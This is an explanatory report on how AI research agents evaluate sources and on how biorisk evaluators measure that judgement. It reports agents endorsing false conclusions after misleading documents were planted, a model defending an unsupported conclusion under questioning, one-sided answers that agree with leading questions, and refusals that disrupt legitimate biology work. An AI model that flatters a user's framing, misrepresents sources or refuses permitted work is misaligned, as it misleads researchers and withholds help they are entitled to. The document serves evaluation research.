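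| Share of questions answered | Incorrect page only | Incorrect page first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| 25% | 33.4 | 14.4 |

The gains are large, but they start from a low level. When Llama-3.1-8B was given only the incorrect page, its accuracy on the roughly one-quarter of questions it answered rose from 30% to 64%. The team trained a separate detector for each reading condition, using questions with known answers. A real agent can't tell whether the only page it found is the incorrect one, so it couldn't choose the right detector. A detector trained on drops in confidence instead of known mistakes was worse at picking out errors than confidence alone. A simpler safeguard would be to ask the model twice, with the sources swapped, and treat a changed answer as a reason for doubt.

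The setup probably exaggerated how readily the models accept incorrect information. They were told to answer from the pages provided, so a model that repeated the incorrect page was partly following instructions. They also had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. Although the questions are medical, the sources are ordinary web pages, which are easier to read than biology papers and usually give much less detail about the evidence.

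### One misleading document

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, through complete investigations of 100 general research tasks, with three different models in each system. In some runs, the material available to the agent included a document that supported a false conclusion. The team counted a failure only if the final report endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it or argued against it.

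No report endorsed the false conclusion without the document, but an average of 54.7% did with one such document. An agent was unlikely to arrive at the same specific falsehood by itself, so the 54.7% is more striking than the zero, especially since the agents could also search the web. Adding more documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three.

Five models with web search had each checked these documents and classed every one as misleading. Three of the five were the models that powered the agents, so the agents often accepted documents that their own underlying models had rejected. Their failures therefore weren't simply due to a lack of ability. However, Zhu and colleagues used only documents that all five models had rejected, so the result doesn't show how often models would catch misleading documents in general.

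*DRNOISE* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. Its agents sometimes solved a task correctly, then gave a false answer to the same task after researchers added one plausible document containing that answer, even though the truthful records were still available.

The timing of the exposure mattered a great deal in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. These are the shares of reports that endorsed the false conclusion:

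| When the misleading material appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research began | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| During the research | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before the final synthesis | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

Early exposure to the false claim did the least damage, which suggests that the main problem is not agents treating their early notes as premises. Early exposure probably did less damage because the agents had time to find better evidence or to drop the claim while condensing their notes, so condensing can remove errors as well as caveats. Even so, about 40% of the reports endorsed a claim that the agent could have checked throughout the investigation. Agents should check their sources when they take notes, but it seems even more important to check whatever they read just before writing.

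Further research can correct an early mistake only if contradicting evidence exists. An agent that read the NgAgo paper in May 2016 would have found no failed replications, however long it searched. Misleading sources can also occur without anyone planting them, such as a retracted paper that isn't labelled as retracted.

The team tried two defences on DeerFlow. Without either, 60 to 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion. The first defence was an instruction at the start to treat everything as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence supported it. This lowered the range to 37 to 57%, depending on the model. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, which lowered the original range to 20 to 58%.

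Using both defences gave a range of 15 to 62%. The combination worked better than either defence alone for two of the models, but slightly worse for the third, Intern-S1-Pro. The checking agent searched the same material as the first agent, so it could find the same misleading documents and accept their claims. A checker with separate sources might do better. An agent that omits every weakly supported claim will also omit some true ones, which these figures don't measure.

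Google's Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of its reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files. An agent may have more reason to trust a file from its user than a page it found online, so the comparison with the open-source systems is only rough.

### Citations that don't support the claim

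Citation errors are a separate problem from trusting a bad source. Checking the citations would catch a wrong reference attached to a true statement, but it would miss a misleading document that the report cites accurately.

The best biomedical evidence comes from *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions. Jeong examined 4,863 citations by agents running on three open-weight models. Only 0.7% referred to papers or trials that did not exist, but an AI judge found that 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claims they were cited for. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective but linked to an eye study that never mentioned vaccines.

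A second AI judge put the rate of wrong citations at 10.6%. At these rates, a report with 40 citations would contain four to six that lead to the wrong paper. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, but a check of 149 citations against the full text gave a similar rate of 16.1%. In a preliminary check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations as wrong, and experts have not yet reviewed the results. The first judge also found that 47% of the real citations only partly supported their claims, so the results depend heavily on how "support" is defined.

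On a harder group of 525 questions, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 responded without searching more than 60% of the time, either declining to answer or relying on memory. Qwen3.6 did so 22% of the time.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on general topics. It tested 14 models, and for the leading ones, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page. But the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims, so a reader who only clicked on a few links could easily miss the unsupported ones.

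In a further test, support fell as the researchers let two of the models make more tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. Their method may exaggerate it, because they counted a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and longer investigations may produce longer passages. The table measures only whether the cited pages support the claims, so it doesn't show that agents should search less. An agent that stops after two searches may miss evidence that would change its conclusion.

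One remedy is to let the agent write from the sources instead of its notes. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's report writer extracts from the original pages, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and report quality stayed about the same. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information worked equally well. The test had only 50 questions, so chance could account for either gain.

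### One-sided answers

An agent can also cite every claim properly yet omit the evidence for one side. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems publicly available in August 2025 on 168 debate questions about general topics such as energy policy. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the position in the question. Among the deep research modes, which search at length before answering, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Microsoft's Copilot.

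Fewer than 20% of the answers were both one-sided and highly confident, so the systems often hedged without presenting the other side. The measure is crude, because one opposing sentence makes an answer count as balanced, and an answer can be one-sided because the evidence is one-sided.

The study also covered 135 questions from experts in fields including medicine. Across both sets, the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. The 97.5% figure is hard to reconcile with another result, that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate.

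Many of the debate questions were leading, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, agreeing with the user each time. A biologist who asks why low oxygen helps cartilage cells may therefore get a well-cited list of reasons with no mention of the laboratory that saw no benefit. It is safer to ask whether low oxygen helps. The same applies to the questions an agent sets itself, because the agent that searched for the best oxygen level was no longer checking whether oxygen mattered.

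## Measuring judgement and its contribution to biological risk

Organisations that test AI models for biological risk already record some of these errors, mostly by having experts question a model and note what they see. SecureBio, an independent testing group, assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three of its biologists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in conversation with the models. When the biologists raised conflicting papers, the models gave balanced arguments, pointed out weaknesses in the experimental systems behind each result, and suggested where each would be most useful. The models also assembled stem-cell protocols from several papers and flagged where the papers differed.

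The biologists also caught one of the models drawing a conclusion that the paper it cited didn't support. The model defended the conclusion when they asked further questions and dropped it only after they pointed out the error. A user who didn't know the paper might have become more convinced with each question. SecureBio mentions "occasional" misreadings in one place and a single instance in another, and doesn't say how many papers came up, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

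One part of the assessment used a study that was still unpublished, so the model couldn't have relied on memory. A biologist described the study's samples and aim, and the model proposed a series of experiments much like the ones in the study. It also interpreted two of the study's figures correctly. This is good evidence that the model can plan experiments and read data, but the task didn't require it to choose between papers.

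SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a later OpenAI model, from June 2026. The model scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, but the biologists who talked to it thought it still needed human input because of its limited "judgement and perspective". The report gives exact scores for knowledge but only one sentence on judgement, which is typical of current evaluations.

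### Poor judgement as a reason for reassurance

Anthropic has counted weak judgement as evidence that a model is less dangerous. Its lower risk threshold for biology and chemistry concerns help for people with basic technical training, and its higher one concerns models that could replace the few specialists whose expertise new weapons would require. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic placed the model below the higher threshold, partly because of its poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and unreliable accounts of the literature's conclusions.

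The model almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found, and only someone who knew the field was likely to notice. It also worked within the user's framing, so its answers were weak when the question was. Yet the same experts described it as a very reliable partner for reviewing literature. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a good summary of 40 papers can still get two wrong. The experts may also have missed errors about papers they hadn't read.

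A similar doubt appears in Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Several experts said the model helped most where the user knew least, but one of them warned that people may get this impression because they are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Users' opinions of an agent's advice are therefore a poor substitute for checking the advice against known outcomes.

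The April assessment concluded that the model couldn't yet tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. That conclusion concerned plans people had written with the model's help, not published papers, so it doesn't directly address how well the model filters the literature. In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates wrote a long laboratory protocol, which graders checked for 18 errors that would each have made it fail. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0. These scores combine finding papers, choosing between them and writing the protocol, so readers can't tell whether an error arose because the writer missed the right paper or trusted the wrong one.

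Expert ratings can also vary widely. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two judged its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent commentary, agrees that the model probably falls below the higher threshold. But it objects that the decision relied heavily on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its biology and chemistry findings. It calls for more experts and new automated tests.

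A developer that treats a model's poor judgement as a safeguard needs to know when that judgement improves. A few experts' impressions would probably reveal a large change but could easily miss a gradual one. It would also be hard to tell from those impressions whether a new model judges papers better or only writes about them more carefully.

### What existing scores leave out

Automated tests give more consistent results than experts do, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests used by eight AI companies. They found that models were quickly approaching the maximum score on most published benchmarks. They argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score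 is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of real work. For example, in some tests a model must find an error planted in a published protocol, but a real user could look up the correct version.

Ho and Berg could say little about the unpublished tests because the companies disclosed so few details. Anthropic, for example, set its threshold for concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic hadn't explained whether scores could exceed 100%. The tests also largely ignored hands-on skill and access to equipment. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was right to add safeguards at the time, since the evidence couldn't rule out a serious risk. The 153-person laboratory trial has since tested hands-on work by novices, but nobody has run an equivalent test of judging sources.

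A newer benchmark, *LifeSciBench* by Liu, Ho and colleagues, tests judgement more directly. It consists of 750 tasks that 173 scientists wrote for OpenAI. Many tasks require a model to weigh imperfect evidence, such as ambiguous data or an animal study that may not apply to people. The scientists also wrote a marking scheme for each task, with 25 criteria on average. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

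| Model | Average share of points | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-science model, scored about eight percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on criteria that involved critique or validation. There were 171 tasks that none of the five models passed. OpenAI built the benchmark and three of the models, as the paper discloses. Newer models would probably score higher.

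In one published task, a model has to judge whether a set of experiments is enough evidence to support developing an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. In the experiments, blocking a protein on human immune cells transplanted into mice reduced brain inflammation. The marking scheme gives five of its 72 points for concluding that the evidence is insufficient and the other 67 for naming particular limitations, such as the mice's weakened immune systems. A model that listed every limitation could therefore get 93% and pass even if it then recommended the antibody, while the right verdict without the expected reasons would get 7%.

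A model's reasons deserve some credit, because it can guess a verdict. But someone choosing between papers mostly needs the model to pick the right one. The right answer in this task is to find fault, as in LABBench2's source-quality task, so it doesn't test whether a model would recognise good evidence.

The models tested on LifeSciBench could also browse the web, so their scores reflect both search and judgement. The marking schemes record experts' views of the evidence, which may differ from the results of testing the claim. LifeSciBench therefore shows how closely a model's reasoning resembles an expert's, but not how many failed experiments the model would prevent.

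### Separating judgement from search

An early test of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse and use other tools, shows how hard it can be to separate judgement from search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while the o3 model averaged 1.5. The two performed about equally on tasks that gained little from retrieving and analysing many sources. The agent may have done better on the ten questions because it found more papers, made better use of them, or both. The comparison also favoured the agent somewhat, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong.

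An experiment can separate the two skills by varying them independently. The papers come either from the agent's own search or from a fixed collection that experts build in advance. Users see them either ranked by the agent for likely reliability or in random order. Combining these options gives four conditions. The figures below are invented and show how often the first method a user picks works.

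| Source of the papers | Random order | Agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own search | 15% | 35% |
| Fixed expert collection | 20% | 50% |

Everyone in the bottom row has the same papers and only the ranking differs, so the rise from 20% to 50% is the contribution of filtering. In the left column, nobody gets a ranking, so the difference between 15% and 20% shows how the agent's search compares with the experts'. A study that tested only the top right condition against ordinary internet users would get a single figure for search and filtering combined.

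The top row shows how well the agent judges papers that it found itself. The ranking adds 20 points there, compared with 30 in the expert collection, partly because fewer of the papers were good to start with. Odds allow a fairer comparison. The ranking multiplies the odds of success by 4 in the expert collection and by about 3 in the agent's own. If it had multiplied them by 4 in both, the success rate in the agent's collection would have been 41% instead of 35%. A shortfall like this could occur if the agent's search and ranking both favour papers for the same bad reason, such as confident wording.

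The agent must not be able to search the web while it ranks the expert collection, because it could find a later paper that reveals the outcome. The users should not be able to search either. The agent could still check a saved copy of a retraction database, since that is a normal part of filtering.

Comparing against random order isolates the effect of the agent's ranking, but it exaggerates uplift because people can already sort papers by relevance or citations. A third column, with papers in the order an ordinary search engine returns them, would show how much the agent's ranking improves on that order. A third row, with papers users found themselves, would show how much the agent's search adds.

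Evaluators need more participants to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50%, they need about 40 independent choices in each condition. For a rise from 20% to 30%, they need about 290. One person can answer several questions, as long as the evaluators randomly assign a condition to each question and account for differences in skill between participants in their analysis.

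### Building the test

The evaluators would start with benign questions that someone has already answered by experiment, such as how to freeze human cartilage cells so that they survive thawing. The answers could come from a replication project, or from a laboratory that has tested several published protocols for its own use. The best source would be replications that are finished but not yet published.

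The evaluators also have to define success before they see any rankings. For the freezing question, a method might count as working if at least two of three independent laboratories got healthy cells by following the published description. A different question, such as whether a reported effect is real, would need its own definition.

Next, the experts build a collection of perhaps 20 reports for each question. Suppose six describe methods that worked, eight describe methods that failed in other laboratories, two come from retracted papers, and four leave out essential details. The six good reports are needed to catch an agent that criticises everything. The laboratories should try the retracted methods too, since some may work.

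The evaluators should report results separately for each kind of bad paper. Removing the two retracted reports requires only a database lookup. Identifying the four incomplete ones takes careful reading and some knowledge of what a protocol needs. The eight that look complete but fail are the hardest to spot, and they matter most for deciding whether an agent has anything like an experienced biologist's judgement.

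The collection could also contain accidental clues. If most of the working methods are recent, an agent could do well by sorting the papers by date. Evaluators can check for this by ranking the papers by date, length and journal reputation. If one of those rankings does as well as the agent's, the test hasn't shown that the agent can appraise an experiment.

The agent then ranks the 20 reports and estimates the probability that each method will work. It should do this several times, with the papers in a different order each time, because models can be sensitive to the order in which they read sources.

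### Scoring rankings and probabilities

A ranking is useful if the methods that work are near the top, where people will try them. Precision among the top k, often called precision at k, measures this. It is the number of working methods among the first k, divided by k. Suppose the agent's first five choices turn out as follows:

| Rank | Agent's probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
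| 1 | 90% | Worked | 0.01 |
| 2 | 80% | Worked | 0.04 |
| 3 | 70% | Failed | 0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | Worked | 0.36 |
| 5 | 20% | Failed | 0.04 |

Three of the five worked, so precision at 5 is 3/5, or 60%. Picking five of the 20 at random would give 30% on average. The evaluators should choose k to match the number of methods a user could realistically try. A laboratory with time for only two would care about precision at 2, which is 100% here.

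The highest possible precision at k depends on the collection. If only two of 20 methods work, even a perfect ranking scores 40% at k = 5. The measure also ignores the order within the top five, so the agent would get the same score whether the working methods came first or last among them.

The Brier score measures the probabilities. For each report, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the method worked and 0 if it failed, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares:

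Brier score = sum of (probability − outcome)² / number of reports

For the first report, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which squares to 0.01. The five squared errors add up to 0.94, so the Brier score is 0.94/5, or about 0.19. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Giving every method a 50% chance would score 0.25.

Suppose another agent ranks the same five methods in the same order but gives them probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 95%. Its precision at 5 is still 60%, but its Brier score is 0.37, much worse than if it had said 50% every time. The two agents are equally useful to someone who only follows the ranking, but the first is much more useful to someone deciding whether to order expensive materials for the third method, because it expressed some doubt.

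The evaluators would calculate the Brier score over all 20 reports. An agent could score 0.21 without reading anything, by giving every report the base rate of 30%, so it must score below 0.21 to show any skill. Because a single Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell good reports from bad ones, the evaluators should also check how often methods worked when the agent gave them, say, a 70 to 80% chance.

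### Comparing people and counting attempts

Novices and experts should rank the same collections, first without the agent's ranking and then, on different questions, with it. The agent's score alone doesn't show how much it helps people, because a novice may ignore good advice and an expert may not need it. If the agent's top choice works 60% of the time but novices who see its ranking make choices that work 40% of the time, they are missing much of the benefit it could give them.

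"Expert level" can also mean several things. OpenAI gave 19 scientists with doctorates a set of open-ended questions about faulty protocols. The median scientist scored 42% and the experts' consensus scored 54%, so a model that scored 48% would be better than a typical expert but worse than the group. The group is the better standard for how good judgement can get, but most laboratories have access to one or two experts at best.

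Evaluators should give people and agents comparable resources, or at least state the difference. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, which involved designing RNA sequences, people had up to three hours and the model could use up to a million tokens (small units of text). The independent review put the price of those tokens at about $50 and estimated that the people's time was worth two to ten times as much. The model might have done better with more tokens. Similarly, an agent that only has time to skim 20 papers might do better if it had time to read them.

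Finally, the evaluators can convert the rankings into attempts saved, as in the earlier model of filtering, but with measured results in place of invented rates. The simplest way is to count how far down the list a user has to go to reach a method that works. If six of 20 methods work and the list is in random order, the user needs three attempts on average. Suppose that on four such questions the agent ranks the first working method first, first, second and third. The average is then 1.75 attempts, so the ranking saves 1.25 attempts per question, or almost four weeks if each attempt takes three weeks.

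That figure applies only if the user carries out every method correctly, so for novices the evaluators would have to combine the rankings with success rates from a laboratory trial. They should do the same calculation for people without the agent. If experts without the agent also need 1.75 attempts, the agent may save them only reading time.

Much of this experiment would be cheap compared with a laboratory trial. Once the outcomes are known, evaluators can test each new model in days, with no new laboratory work. Obtaining the outcomes is the expensive part, and developers and evaluators could share that cost.

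### Remembered outcomes

A model can appear to have good judgement because its training data included the outcomes it is being tested on. If the data included a failed replication, the model may rank the original paper low without identifying any flaw in the experiment. The best protection is to test it on outcomes that became available after the training data ended. The model can still use knowledge of older events, since a biologist would also distrust a paper from a laboratory whose previous work had proved unreliable.

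OpenAI warns that a model that can browse may also score highly by finding answers instead of working them out. OpenAI once reported 43% for o3 with browsing on the protocol questions, but the score fell after it did more to keep the model from finding the answers.

SecureBio says in a statement of its testing principles that it keeps some questions entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It also puts canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text, into its tests and checks for questions that have leaked. Developers receive only summary results, so they can't tune a model to particular questions. These measures slow leaks, but they can't prevent models from learning replication outcomes that have already been published, so a test built on replications would need new ones every year or so.

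Private industrial data may be the most practical source for measuring judgement. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used 1,000 unpublished designs from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The designs were for protein shells that carry a treatment into cells, and models had to estimate the probability that each shell would assemble properly. Anthropic scored the answers by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the estimates rank the designs, so an overconfident model could score as well as a well-calibrated one. A Brier score, which penalises overconfidence, could be calculated from the same answers. Companies that have tried many published protocols could supply similar data for testing how well models judge papers.

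### Disputed outcomes

The answer key may be wrong. A method that failed in one laboratory might have worked in another, and experts who read the same passages often disagree about what the passages show. Testing each method in three laboratories instead of one helps, and where the results differ, the evaluators can keep them all instead of forcing a verdict. If a method worked in two of the three laboratories, an agent that gave it a 67% chance would get a Brier score of 0.22, the best possible for that method, while an agent that gave it 95% would get 0.30.

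Another option is to keep only questions on which experts agree. For LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues required either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a similar check for a set of genetics problems. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 questions and considered whether the intended answer could be identified. Filtering questions this way makes the scores more trustworthy, but it tends to remove the cases where judgement is hardest. Scoring answers against experimental outcomes avoids that trade-off, because an experiment can show whether a method works even when experts disagree about whether it will.

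Errors in an answer key lower the scores of the most careful agents the most. ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% on a test of simple general facts, below o3's 95.4%. OpenAI looked into the difference and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the marking, including facts that Wikipedia may have got wrong. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of the answers they marked wrong, especially those from a model that otherwise seems better.

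### Refusals that look like inability

Models often refuse to discuss biology that could be dangerous, and evaluators can easily mistake a refusal for ignorance. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 42% if evaluators count refusals as errors and 70% if they exclude the refused questions. Its ability lies between 42% and 82%, depending on how many of the 40 it could have answered correctly.

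SecureBio reports some test scores both with and without refusals, but scores that exclude refusals can mislead when a model refuses many questions. Claude Opus 4, an older model, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on one of SecureBio's tests when refusals were excluded, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may well have been easier than the rest.

Models sometimes refuse a task but still provide at least part of the answer. On one task in the GPT-5.5 assessment, the model wholly or partly refused 23% of the time but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. In other tasks, it declined and then offered an alternative that met many of the original requirements. Evaluators therefore have to score what the model provided and record the refusal separately.

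Developers can supply a version of the model without its usual refusals, as SecureBio asks, but the training that removes refusals may also change other behaviour. Experts saw poor judgement in Mythos 5.1, but they mostly used a version without the normal safeguards. Anthropic suspects the problem was somewhat worse in that version, though it saw similar weaknesses in the released model. An evaluator who used only the altered version might therefore underestimate the released model's judgement. Running the benign test on both versions would measure the difference.

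Using benign questions reduces refusals but doesn't eliminate them. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that refusals disrupt legitimate research, and quotes a bioengineer whose daily experience with the leading models in May 2026 was "one of frustration". The model that marks the answers can also refuse, which left nine of 168 literature questions unscored in a rerun of the benchmark from Laurent and colleagues. The rerun excluded these questions instead of counting them as wrong, which is fairer to the model under test but slightly changes the set of questions.

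### From benign subjects to hazardous ones

The hardest step is drawing conclusions about hazardous biology from a test that contains none. There is good reason to expect some of the skill measured to carry over, because looking for a control group, noticing a missing quantity and comparing two laboratories' conditions are general skills. SecureBio already uses one of its tests, on rare expert knowledge, as what OpenAI calls a benign proxy for riskier tasks.

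The number of attempts a filter saves on cartilage cells can't be assumed to hold for another subject, because it depends partly on the share of methods that work, which differs between fields. An agent that learned to judge large medical literatures might do worse in a field with few papers, or one whose papers leave out more details. Developers may also have removed some hazardous material from the training data.

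Evaluators can test how well the skill transfers without using anything dangerous. They could run the experiment in several benign fields that differ in size, age and reliability, such as cell culture, plant breeding, fruit fly genetics and food microbiology. If the agent's ranking multiplies the odds of success by about 4 in all of them, a similar figure in an untested field is plausible. If the multiplier ranges from 1.2 to 8, the average is not a sound basis for extrapolation. A few authorised specialists could then run a restricted version on sensitive subjects and publish only whether the result fell within the range found in the benign fields.

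Ho and Berg's point about benchmarks applies here too. If the agent's ranking is no better than random order on ordinary biology, it is unlikely to help much with a harder and more obscure literature. A large effect is more difficult to interpret, because the user would still need materials, equipment and skill, and the agent might refuse to help. OpenAI applies safeguards before it has such a result. It treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the three GPT-5.6 models the same classification.

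For developers that treat a model's poor judgement as evidence of lower risk, as Anthropic partly did with Mythos 5.1, the test would be most useful as a warning that judgement is improving. If one model's ranking doubles the odds of choosing a method that works and its successor's ranking multiplies them by six, the weakness the developer relied on is disappearing, even if experts who talk to the successor still find plenty to criticise.
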